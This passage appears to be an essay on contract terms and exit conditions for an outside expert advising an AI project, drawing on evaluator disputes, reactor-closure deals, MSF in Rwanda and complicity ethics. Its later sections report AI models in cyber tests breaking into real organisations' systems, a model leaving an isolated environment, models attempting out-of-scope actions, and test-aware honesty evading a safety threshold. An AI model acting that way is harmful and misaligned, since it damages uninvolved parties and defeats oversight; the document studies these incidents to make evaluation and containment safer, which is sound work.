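A client that can veto publication can release the favorable findings and withhold the rest. Many evaluations have taken place on such terms. In June 2026, METR (2026) disclosed at the start of its review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a milder arrangement, in which evaluators could publish independently after a company had reviewed, and possibly redacted, their work.

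Evaluators can still publish unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small, poorly framed survey. METR published the review alongside its original version and explained the changes, so readers could see how the exchange with Anthropic had affected the text.

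Even an evaluator with a right to publish may hold back to keep its access. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its need for good relationships with companies affected which redactions it challenged. It also left out some unflattering claims. METR and Redwood said that in the Hugging Face inquiry they worried a harsh report would discourage other developers from inviting evaluators in after an accident. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

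Even when a contract removes the client's veto, the evaluator can still want to be invited back, which is a serious weakness in the arrangement. METR is more exposed to this pressure than an expert who never expects to work for the invented team again.

A good publication term sets a date and gives the client advance notice but no right of approval. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR sent companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. The term should also limit redactions to named categories and let the expert say that material has been removed. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has some of these features. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect the report. Transluce has less freedom because it cannot tell the public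 what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

It is too early to judge how well Anthropic's terms work. METR published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but it had published similar reviews before it had employee-level access. A better test will come when METR wants to publish something damaging that Anthropic has not already disclosed.

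### Freedom to warn, and the staff who talk to evaluators

Urgent warnings cannot wait until a report is due. The contract should therefore explicitly allow the expert to tell officials, or anyone in danger, about a serious and imminent risk, despite its confidentiality clause. Without this exception, an expert who discovers that someone is stealing the hypothetical team's model may have to choose between staying silent and risking a lawsuit.

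Evaluators also depend on employees who will share information with them, and those employees have more to lose. At the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that managers told him verbally, without giving details, that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

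Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he worried OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. Wang did not link her own case to METR so directly, but she argued that the dismissals showed everyone still at OpenAI that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

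OpenAI gave a different account. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety organisation, according to a report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

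Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right, because the company has not published the findings of its investigation. Balesni's fear about METR has not come true so far. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI then included METR among its assessors in November. All three former employees still regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

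The dismissals could make evaluations worse even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because employees who are unsure what they may disclose will probably say less than the rules allow. Apollo's terms also prevent it from publishing what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers at least know where to be suspicious.

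The expert should ask the invented founders to tell all 60 engineers in writing that they may answer any of the expert's questions without a manager present, and that the company will not punish them for it. The message should name anything the engineers must not discuss, such as customers' data. If the founders insist on attending every interview, the expert can assume the engineers are leaving things out.

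### Use of the expert's name

A client can keep using an expert's name long after the work has ended, or present a small task as a full endorsement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists building trust in the company's own evaluations as one purpose of outside tests. That is acceptable if the trust is in proportion to the work done.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic consisted of informal pilots, and that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had to correct the public because people apparently believed that it officially oversaw the leading companies and would have raised the alarm if anything were badly wrong. This false belief could make the public less careful even if no company had lied.

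Although the expert refused request (d), a factual statement about the review is acceptable if the expert writes it, such as "An outside expert reviewed our safety tests in January 2027, and the full report is on our website." The founders should agree to use no other wording, to publish the report in full, and to remove the statement if the model changes substantially. Words such as "certified", "approved" or "partner" on a company's website suggest that the company has made no such agreement.

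### Conditions for leaving

The contract should let the expert end the work at any time and say why, because an expert who can't leave loses influence over the client, and leaving without explanation doesn't alert anyone to a problem. It should also list events that will make the expert leave, such as a refusal to hand over the logs, so that the founders cannot portray the departure as a personal quarrel.

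METR's pilot for its Frontier Risk Report offered companies a "silent exit", which let them withdraw without public notice. This may have persuaded cautious companies to take part, and METR says that its need for good relationships influenced the design. But it also meant that readers could not treat a company's absence as a sign of trouble.

Short contracts let OpenAI quietly drop an evaluator whose report it dislikes, because it can decline to renew the contract instead of dismissing the evaluator. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce have said they intend to do a second assessment in early 2027. If it doesn't happen, Transluce should be free to explain why.

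### Paying for safer reactors in return for promises to close them

Some terms are promises about what the client will do after receiving help. Western governments relied on such promises in the 1990s, when they paid for safety work at Soviet-designed nuclear reactors. The oldest of these reactors lacked a strong containment building, and others were the type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. The donors faced much the same problem as an adviser to a dangerous AI project, because better equipment would make a reactor safer but also make it easier to justify running it longer.

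In 1992 G7 leaders agreed to fund urgent improvements. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which supports formerly communist economies, set up the Nuclear Safety Account in 1993 to manage the donors' money. Each government that received a grant made commitments in return.

| Reactors | Commitment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1 and 2, Bulgaria | Close in 1997 if replacement power was available (1993 agreement) | Closed at the end of 2002 |
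| Kozloduy 3 and 4, Bulgaria | Close in 1998 on similar conditions (1993 agreement) | Closed at the end of 2006 |
| Ignalina 1 and 2, Lithuania | Do not replace the reactors' fuel channels, which would limit their lives (1994 agreement) | Closed at the end of 2004 and 2009 |
| Chernobyl, Ukraine | Close by 2000 (1995 memorandum with the G7, followed by a 1996 grant) | Last reactor closed on 15 December 2000 |
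| Older reactors at three Russian plants | Thorough safety reviews before long-term operation, with no fixed closing date (1995 agreement) | Some closed between 2016 and 2020, while others have licences into the 2030s |

Bulgaria missed its closure dates by five and eight years. The condition about replacement power gave it grounds for delay, but the small size of the grant, about 24 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro), was probably a bigger problem. If Kozloduy's four older reactors, with a combined capacity of 1,760 megawatts, ran 65% of the time, they produced about 10 million megawatt-hours a year, worth $250 million at an assumed price of $25 per megawatt-hour. The grant was worth little more than a tenth of that. Bulgaria also received the equipment before it had to close any reactors, so the donors had nothing left to withhold when the dates arrived.

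The safety work even strengthened the case for keeping the reactors open. Bulgarian officials argued that units 3 and 4 had become safe enough to keep running, and cited a favourable inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2002.

The prospect of joining the European Union led Bulgaria and Lithuania to close the reactors. In 1999 the European Commission required acceptable closing dates from Bulgaria before membership talks could start. Bulgaria shut units 3 and 4 on the last day of 2006 and joined the Union the next day. Lithuania committed to closing dates in its accession treaty. In a 2008 referendum, most of those who voted wanted to keep the second Ignalina reactor running, but turnout was too low for the result to count, and the government closed the reactor on schedule.

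Ukraine met its deadline even though it was not about to join the Union. The 1995 memorandum described a package of about $2.3 billion in grants and loans, roughly a hundred times Bulgaria's grant, and much of it was still unpaid as the deadline approached. The bank's directors approved a loan towards two replacement reactors only eight days before Chernobyl closed. Ukraine also had other reasons to shut Chernobyl, which was notorious and in poor condition. The donors had no large reward to offer Russia and no fixed date to enforce, and several of the reactors there are still running.

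Four countries are too few to prove a rule, and they differed in their politics and need for electricity. But the pattern suggests that a client is likely to keep an expensive promise only if it still expects something worth more in return. The grants may have been worthwhile anyway, because the reactors ran more safely while they stayed open. But a donor who gave money only because Bulgaria had promised to close the reactors by 1998 would not have got the closures on time.

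### Terms for the example project

The founders of the hypothetical team have no famous company to protect and may never need this expert again, so the expert should rely as little as possible on their goodwill. The following terms would cover the review of the safety tests in request (a) and any later help with teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests, which is the safer part of request (c).

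| Subject | Term | If the founders break it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The expert reviews safety tests and security, and does not advise on training runs | Decline the extra question or stop work |
| Access | The expert chooses which logs to read and interviews engineers in private | Publish what the founders withheld |
| Pay | The founders pay a fixed fee before work begins, and give no shares | Do not start |
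| Publication | The report appears 14 days after the founders receive a draft, without passwords, customer data or unrepaired security faults | Publish on the date |
| Warning | The expert may report serious danger, and engineers may speak freely | Warn anyway, and report any retaliation |
| Name | The founders use only the agreed sentence | Correct it publicly, then sue if necessary |
| Stopping | A named person halts the run or the release if a test passes a written limit | Leave, say why, and tell the investor and computer supplier |
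| Further help | Work on (c) starts only after the expert has checked that someone can halt the run and that access to the weights is limited | Withhold the help |

The expert can enforce most of these terms without a court. For instance, the expert keeps the right to publish by never signing it away. The founders might still threaten a lawsuit to delay the report, but a publication date in the contract would make that threat much weaker. Misuse of the expert's name is also fairly easy to deal with, since a public correction embarrasses the company and American trademark law allows lawsuits over false endorsements.

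The protection for engineers is weaker because the expert can publicise a dismissal but can't reverse it. The expert should tell the engineers this before interviewing them.

The promise to stop is the hardest to enforce. If the founders ignore a bad test result, the expert loses no money, so a court might award only token damages. American courts also generally refuse to enforce a fixed penalty that is far larger than the expected loss. A judge could order the founders to keep their promise, but the order might come after they have released the model.

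The expert's help is too small a reward to make up for this. At $2 per chip per hour, the 58,000 chips that the hypothetical team rents would cost about $2.8 million a day, so stopping the run for a week could waste nearly $20 million. A founder would not give that up to keep a safety reviewer, just as Bulgaria did not give up its electricity for a modest grant.

The investor could hold the founders to the stopping rule by releasing the $280 million for the run in four equal parts, each depending on a written report that the rule was still in force. The founders would then risk $70 million every time they broke it. The computer supplier could also agree to suspend the job when the named person asks. Both have other clients and a reputation to protect, so their promises are more reliable than the founders'. But the investor wants the model finished and might release the money regardless of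 the report, so the expert should send it to the supplier too.

If neither will agree, the expert should go back to the estimate of danger and assume that the founders may ignore the advice. In the earlier invented figures, help with (a) and (c) raised the team's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 and cut the risk from its model from 4% to 3%. The cut happens only if the founders act on what they learn. If q is the chance that they do, the help lowers the total danger only if:

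0.6 × (4% − q × 1%) < 2%

This requires q to be above two-thirds. Founders who have refused every enforceable promise probably do not deserve that much confidence. The expert could instead limit the help to reviewing the safety tests, which helps the team succeed much less than (c) does, and publish the findings whether or not the founders act on them.

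## When advice is not followed, or the adviser's own work does harm

A signed agreement gives the expert access but does not make the founders listen. They may thank the expert for every memo and change nothing, while telling investors that a safety specialist advises them. The expert's own work can also do harm. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during tests that an outside evaluator had set up.

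### xAI and its safety adviser

Dan Hendrycks is a computer scientist who founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. In the spring of 2023 the Center's newsletter, which he edits, warned that a new AI company run by Elon Musk would probably increase competition and leave developers less time for safety. Musk launched the company, xAI, that July with Hendrycks as its safety adviser. According to TIME, his recruitment began when he emailed one of xAI's senior employees to ask how the company would approach safety.

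He took a salary of $1 a year and no shares, to avoid conflicts of interest. He said his warning about competition still stood, and that Musk had "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race." But he expected Musk's wealth to make xAI a leading company anyway, and preferred to advise it on making its systems as safe as possible. The argument that a project will go ahead regardless was stronger here than for the invented team, because Musk could buy almost anything xAI lacked.

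Hendrycks later accepted a similar post at Scale AI, which labels training data, for $12 a year. *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) also describes a dispute over his investment in Gray Swan, which makes tools for auditing AI. Critics saw a conflict of interest because he was helping to draft a California bill that they said would make companies use such tools. He promised to sell his stake.

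Token pay removes one reason for an adviser to keep quiet and lets them leave without losing income. But a company that pays $1 for advice loses nothing by ignoring it, and the adviser may still want to keep their access.

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless". Marks works for a competitor, but anyone could check that the system card was missing. Hendrycks rejected the claim that xAI had done no safety testing. He said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

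The company was more open about some visible failures. xAI apologised after an earlier version of Grok praised Adolf Hitler. When it found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own, the company changed the model's standing instructions and published the details.

xAI published a model card and a risk framework that August. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* concentrates on the rule for releasing a model that might escape human control. xAI would accept this risk if the model lied less than half the time on a test called MASK, which pressures a model to contradict something it otherwise states as true. An older model, Grok 2, had lied 63% of the time. The post argues that the limit is far too lax, and that a model with harmful aims could behave honestly during a test because it recognised the test. It gives xAI some credit for its plans on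 transparency and outside review.

MASK is a rare clue to Hendrycks's influence because he helped create it. xAI may well have adopted the test on his advice, but outsiders can't tell from the framework whether he proposed the limit of one half or argued for a much stricter one.

The first version of xAI's model card for Grok 4 cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had found that, without safeguards, the model might plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much like other leading models. Within about two days, xAI removed the institute's name and this finding without announcing the change. It kept the claim that "third-party testing" had found the model less skilled at cyberattacks than a human professional.

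In 2026 two former OpenAI employees, Steven Adler and Page Hedley, joined several non-profits in a letter to prospective investors in SpaceX, which had bought xAI. WIRED reports that they asked for a public safety and governance plan if xAI was going to keep building frontier models. They cited a Washington Post report that only "two or three" people at xAI worked on safety in January, but acknowledged that xAI had recently expanded an agreement under which the government tests its models before release. Staff numbers matter to an adviser because somebody has to carry out the advice. Three people could rewrite a policy but could hardly also test every new model thoroughly.

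Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer, sued the company. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, he alleges that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to speak to the company's leaders about AI safety. He also alleges that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba flouted Musk's instructions. xAI did not immediately respond to the allegations. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Ba, who led xAI's research and safety work, announced his departure in February 2026. In October a former xAI engineer took complaints about Grok's safety and his own dismissal to the New York City Council, according to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026). If Kim is right, an adviser could have convinced Musk and still changed nothing, because the person in charge of the research disagreed.

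SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor page from a Singaporean conference on AI, still listed Hendrycks as xAI's adviser and head of the Center for AI Safety in April 2025. Nolan described him as advising xAI that July, but it is unclear whether he still does. In 2026 the Center appointed Kim as its president, which suggests that it takes his complaints about xAI seriously.

### What outsiders would need to see

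Outsiders cannot see what Hendrycks advised or how much of it xAI adopted. He may have urged the company to publish its test results without success, or never raised the matter. He may also have privately talked xAI out of something worse. It would therefore be unfair to blame him for the company's record, and unjustified to treat his presence as evidence that the company is safe.

A published list of recommendations would help. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, cannot order an airline or a regulator to act, but it publishes each recommendation, records the reply and states whether it considers the reply acceptable. An adviser to an AI company could publish a similar list once a year, giving the date and subject of each recommendation, the company's decision and who made it. The list could omit security faults until the company had repaired them. Readers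 would learn more even from bare totals, such as 14 recommendations of which the company adopted five, than from a job title.

Advisers can also say publicly that their involvement is not an endorsement. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj, 2026), he wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that people should judge developers by behaviour they can verify from outside. His statement makes it harder for OpenAI to use his name as reassurance, but it does not show whether the company follows his advice. He also has more power than an outside expert, because he is a board member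 and sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

### Doctors in the Rwandan refugee camps

If a project ignores an adviser's advice, the adviser has to decide whether continuing to work with it does any good. In 1994 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) split over a much harsher version of this choice. After Hutu extremists in Rwanda had killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, about two million Rwandans fled to neighbouring countries. In the camps in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, cholera and other diseases killed tens of thousands of them within weeks.

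MSF's doctors went to the camps to treat the sick, but many organisers of the genocide had fled there too, along with soldiers and militiamen, and they controlled much of daily life. They exaggerated the number of refugees to get extra food, attacked people who wanted to go home, and prepared for another war.

The charity's national sections largely agreed on these facts. In November 1994 the French section decided to leave, arguing that its aid had become a resource for the killers. Other sections, including the Belgian and Dutch, stayed because most of the refugees had killed nobody and still needed doctors. They hoped to reduce the theft of aid and press for change from inside. The Belgian and Dutch sections left in 1995, when they judged that too little had changed.

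Neither leaving nor staying broke the leaders' hold on the camps, so the outcome doesn't give either side of the argument much support. Other agencies carried on the medical work after the withdrawal, and few governments were willing to send troops to separate the killers from the other refugees. The leaders kept control until Rwandan-backed forces attacked the camps in late 1996. Fiona Terry, who worked in the camps for the French section, later argued in *Condemned to Repeat?* (2002) that aid can prolong the suffering it is meant to relieve.

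Other advisers can learn from when the French section left. If it had left in July, cholera patients would have died. By November the epidemic was over and other doctors were present, so leaving did the refugees less harm, while the leaders were still benefiting from the aid as much as before. An AI expert should likewise avoid leaving halfway through an urgent repair, such as shutting a thief out of a project's servers, but should not treat the next routine task as a reason to stay.

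The doctors in the camps had a stronger reason to stay than an expert advising an AI company usually has. Sick refugees depended on the doctors and could not go elsewhere, whereas the hypothetical founders could hire another reviewer or postpone their run if the expert left.

### Psychologists at Guantánamo Bay

American psychologists made a more direct claim that their presence prevented harm. After 2001, some advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay and other military prisons. In 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association, the profession's main body, decided that this was ethical, partly on the grounds that psychologists helped keep interrogations safe, legal and effective. Most of the task force's voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence services.

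In 2014 the association hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. Hoffman reported the next year that some of its officials had secretly worked with Defense Department officials to keep the profession's ethics rules from restricting military psychologists more than the department's own rules did. He concluded that the association's officials mainly wanted to please the department, an important employer of psychologists. He also found that they had avoided looking into evidence of abuse, so the association had spent years telling the public that psychologists made interrogations safer without checking whether this was true.

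The claim had some basis, because a psychologist in the room might notice that a prisoner was close to collapse and stop the session. Some of the military psychologists named in the report say that they did prevent abuse, and they and others sued Hoffman and the association for defamation. But in 2005 Justice Department lawyers relied partly on the presence of medical and psychological staff to conclude that the CIA's harshest methods were lawful. A psychologist who protected a prisoner during a session could therefore also have helped to justify further use of those methods.

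In August 2015 the association's council voted almost unanimously to bar psychologists from national security interrogations. Nothing in the public record suggests that Hendrycks and xAI had any arrangement like the one Hoffman described. But anyone who claims that an adviser makes a project safer should be able to say who has checked that claim.

### Signs that an adviser has become cover

An adviser gives a project cover when the project gains more from appearing to take advice than the public gains from the advice. This can happen without the project intending it, and others may notice before the adviser does. Each sign in the table has an innocent explanation that the expert should try to rule out.

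| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The project mentions the adviser whenever critics raise safety, but cannot name a decision that the advice changed | The changes are confidential, and the adviser can confirm them |
| The adviser learns of major decisions after the project has made them | An emergency left no time to ask |
| The project adopts only advice that costs it nothing | The expensive advice was bad, and the project explained why |
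| The adviser vouches for tests without having seen the results | Someone independent has seen them |
| A safety limit moves when the project is about to cross it | New evidence justifies the change, and the project publishes it |
| The adviser no longer asks what happened to earlier recommendations | None, because asking takes five minutes |

The last sign depends entirely on the adviser. Hoffman's report describes officials who found it convenient not to ask, and an expert who has grown fond of a project's staff may also avoid asking, even without any secret agreement.

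### Conditions for leaving that the expert can fix in advance

People who leave often remain unsure whether they should have. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he later said he was still not convinced that he would have less impact "by staying and doing safety research." An expert who waits to feel certain may therefore never leave. Deciding is easier before the work starts, when the expert has no friendships or half-finished improvements to leave behind.

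The expert could start by counting how many recommendations the project adopts. Suppose the expert thinks the hypothetical founders are equally likely to be serious about safety or to want only cover. Suppose also that serious founders would have an 80% chance of adopting each burdensome recommendation, and founders who want cover a 20% chance. Each adoption then multiplies the odds that the founders are serious by four, and each refusal divides them by four.

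If the founders adopt three of the first five recommendations, the odds are 4³ ÷ 4² = 4 to 1, so there is an 80% chance that they are serious. The chance that they will follow the next recommendation is:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

If they adopt only two of the five, the chance that they are serious falls to 20%, and the chance that they will follow the next recommendation falls to 32%. In the earlier invented figures, help with both (a) and (c) lowered the danger only if the founders were more than two-thirds likely to act on it. Adopting three recommendations puts them just above that threshold. The expert could therefore write down, before starting, that practical help with (c) will end unless the founders carry out at least three of the first five recommendations by an agreed date.

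The result depends on the assumed percentages and on counting only recommendations that require the founders to spend money or time. Founders who adopt ten suggestions that require neither, but refuse to let anyone halt the run, have given very little evidence that they will follow advice. The expert should count a recommendation as adopted only after checking that the founders made the change.

The expert should leave, regardless of the count, if the founders falsify a test result, punish an engineer for speaking to the expert, or start the main run after agreeing to wait. If someone on the project misuses the expert's name, the expert might give one warning and three days to correct it, since a careless employee could be to blame. If it happens again, the expert should end the arrangement.

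Before the review starts, the expert should give these conditions to a colleague with no stake in the project, who will ask at each deadline whether the founders have met them. The expert should tell the colleague the reason for extending a deadline before doing so. The expert can make one exception, for a danger that would grow if the expert left that day, and should set a date when the exception ends. MSF's French section stayed through the cholera epidemic but did not treat every later illness as a new emergency.

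### Evaluations that reached real systems

An expert who leaves a project stops giving it cover, but an expert's own work may do harm even when a project follows all the advice. Irregular, an Israeli company, builds simulated computer networks in which AI developers test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks. It has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the summer of 2026, all three disclosed that models in Irregular's tests had attacked real systems. These incidents were separate from the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models left an isolated environment.

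The Israeli business site CTech reports the findings of Irregular's investigation. One test examined whether a model would help a dishonest employee reach private data in a company's database. Irregular's engineers mistakenly gave the imaginary company a name that matched a real internet address. The environment was also connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told its models that it was not. Another CTech article quotes an explanation that a model failed at its task, looked online for a solution, and did not understand that it was now dealing with the real world.

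The harm required both mistakes. Without an internet connection, the models could not have reached the real company, and if nobody had owned the name, there would have been no company by that name for them to mistake for part of the exercise. Telling the models that the environment was isolated probably made matters worse, because it gave them a reason to treat whatever they found as fictional.

| Developer | Disclosed | Who was affected | Explanation |
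|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations, whose working systems the models entered | A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One unidentified institution, whose website a model broke into | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | 5 August | One unnamed company | A misconfiguration by Irregular |

The details come from Hamit (2026), *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, and Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Meta's model also altered the unnamed company's internal environment, according to a report by The Information, summarised in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. None of the victims had agreed to take part in a test, and the public cannot ask them what damage the break-ins did because the developers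 did not identify them.

Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. If a single run was responsible for each of the three organisations, the rate was about one in 47,000. An evaluator who carried out 1,000 runs at that rate would have only a 2% chance of an incident, but one who carried out 100,000 would have a chance of:

1 − (1 − 1/47,000)^100,000 ≈ 88%

More than one run may have reached each organisation, and most of the runs Anthropic reviewed probably did not use the faulty scenario, so the rate within that scenario was presumably higher. An evaluator that runs this many tests cannot dismiss such errors as rare. The problem was worse because three competitors relied on Irregular, so one mistake reached all of them.

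### Who accepted the blame, and what changed

Meta blamed Irregular, while Anthropic's wording divided the blame between the two companies. Irregular admitted fault, attributing the matching name to human error. It also stressed that the Meta incident involved neither a "sandbox escape" (a model breaking out of an isolated environment) nor a sophisticated attack. That distinction matters to engineers, because using access that was left open takes less skill than breaking through security, but it matters much less to the company whose systems the model reached.

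Irregular told Meta about the breach, and Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes measures it has taken and plans for a white paper on running cyber tests securely. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts thought the account left key questions unanswered. Irregular's account added nothing to what the developers had already disclosed and did not give the total number of incidents. One matching name also does not obviously explain how Anthropic's models reached three organisations.

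Irregular sells its services to the companies it tests and has raised $80 million from investors, so it has reasons to present the failure as small. Its clients have reasons to blame someone else for it. An evaluator that expects openness from developers should publish what it would demand of them after an accident: the number of incidents, when each began, who noticed it, how long that took, and what the victims lost.

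The UK AI Security Institute reported a different problem in 122 of its own runs, where models attempted actions outside the scope of their tests. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that, according to the institute, the attempts failed, it found no real-world harm, and no model escaped its sandbox. If no model escaped, the models were presumably using access that the tests allowed them. The institute would then need to restrict that access or monitor it more closely, because repairing the sandbox's containment would not help.

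The absence of harm is reassuring, but 122 is a small number. If each run was one independent attempt with the same chance p of success, the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes is:

1 − 0.05^(1/122) ≈ 2.4%

The record is therefore compatible with a success rate of about one in 41 attempts. Later models may also be better at such attacks, so the true rate could rise without any change in the tests.

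### Running tests on the example project's model

An expert who only reads the hypothetical team's test reports cannot cause this kind of accident, but one who runs tests on the model can. Testing would otherwise be the best way to check the model without teaching the team how to improve it. The earlier calculation of danger left out accidents in the expert's own work, so the expert should add them before choosing to test. A break-in at one company is far less serious than the disasters in that calculation, and the precautions take little effort, so the risk is usually a reason to test carefully rather than to avoid testing.

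The expert should start without an internet connection and add one only if a test cannot work without it. Fictional companies should use addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own them. Someone who did not build the environment should then check that nothing inside it can reach the outside world. Anthropic's experience shows that it is not enough for the developer to believe the environment is isolated.

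Someone with the power to stop any run should be on duty during the tests. If nobody checks a three-day run until it ends, it could cause damage the whole time. The hypothetical team has no safety staff, so the expert must either supply this person or shorten the tests to fit the hours when someone can watch.

The contract should specify who will tell an affected company and who will pay for repairs. If a model reaches a real system, the expert should stop all runs, keep the logs and contact the system's owner the same day, even if the founders would prefer to investigate first. The owner may need to change passwords or restore data within hours. The expert should also tell any other client whose models use the same environment, because the same mistake may already be affecting them.

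## How much responsibility the adviser bears

Suppose the founders of the invented team ignore most of the expert's advice and release their model, and someone then uses it to injure hundreds of people. The expert had no power to stop the founders. A court would ask whether the expert was careless or knowingly helped a crime, but people can share the blame for a harm without breaking any law. The founders are mainly to blame on any plausible view. Philosophers disagree about whether an adviser's share depends on what the advice caused, on what the adviser meant to take part in, or on both.

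### Lepora and Goodin's formula

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor at Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin worked out a detailed method for judging such cases. In their 2017 summary of the book, they specify that a person is complicit only if their contribution to the wrong is secondary and at least potentially causal.

People who commit a wrong together are directly responsible for it rather than merely complicit. People who only approve of a wrong or look away from it are not complicit if this changes nothing, though they may deserve blame for something else. Looking away becomes complicity when it encourages the wrongdoer, for example when a thief steals again because he knows a witness will keep quiet.

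Lepora and Goodin summarise the blame for a complicit act in a formula:

pro tanto blameworthiness for an act of complicity = function of (badness, responsibility, contribution, shared purpose)

"Pro tanto" means that the blame counts against the act but that something else may outweigh it. The book's full names for the four inputs are "badness of principal wrongdoing", "responsibility for contributory act", "extent of contribution" and "extent of shared purpose with principal wrongdoer". They work as follows:

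- **Badness** measures the wrong and not the wrongdoer's character. In one of the book's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim kills a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but he acts under duress, so Sam is more to blame.
- **Responsibility** requires that the contributor acted voluntarily, knew or should have known that the act would contribute, and knew or should have known that the result was wrong. If any of these is missing, the blame is zero.
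- **Contribution** covers how central the act was, how close it came to the harm, whether anyone could reverse it, when it happened, and how far the contributor helped to make the plan or followed it. A back-up assassin who never fires still counts, because the first one might have missed.
- **Shared purpose** is how far the contributor wants what the wrongdoer wants. It increases the blame, but a person can be complicit without it.

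Joseph Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the formula in symbols, where CB is complicit blameworthiness and the other letters stand for the four factors:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

If the formula is read literally, someone who shares the founders' aims but does nothing to help them is to blame, because its second half does not depend on any contribution. Lepora and Goodin do not regard that person as complicit, so the formula applies only when someone has contributed to a wrong.

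This matters for the invented team because training its model is legal. The project is wrong only if it exposes strangers to a serious danger that they have not accepted and that the founders could reduce. The founders would deny that it does, and if they are right, the expert is not complicit in any wrong.

### Doctors who treat torture victims

*The Tortured Patient* (Lepora and Millum, 2011) discusses a harsher case, which makes it easier to see how an act can be wrong in itself and still be the right thing to do. A government asks doctors to treat the prisoners it tortures. Professional codes forbid any complicity in torture but also direct doctors to act in their patients' interests, and a doctor in a prison may be unable to do both.

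In one of Lepora and Millum's cases, interrogators have beaten a prisoner so badly that he may die without expert care. If a doctor heals him, they will probably torture him again. Lepora and Millum think she cannot decide without asking him whether he wants treatment. If he does and she treats him for that reason, she helps the torturers but shares none of their aims, so her complicity is slight. A colleague who gives the same treatment for the prison's pay is more complicit, because she earns that pay by carrying out the torturers' orders.

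In another case, the authorities want a certificate of fitness so that they can adjust the torture to the prisoner's health. The prisoner has a weak heart and wants to survive. Lepora and Millum would have the doctor write the certificate but mention only what could kill the prisoner, because a full medical report might reveal his fears to the interrogators.

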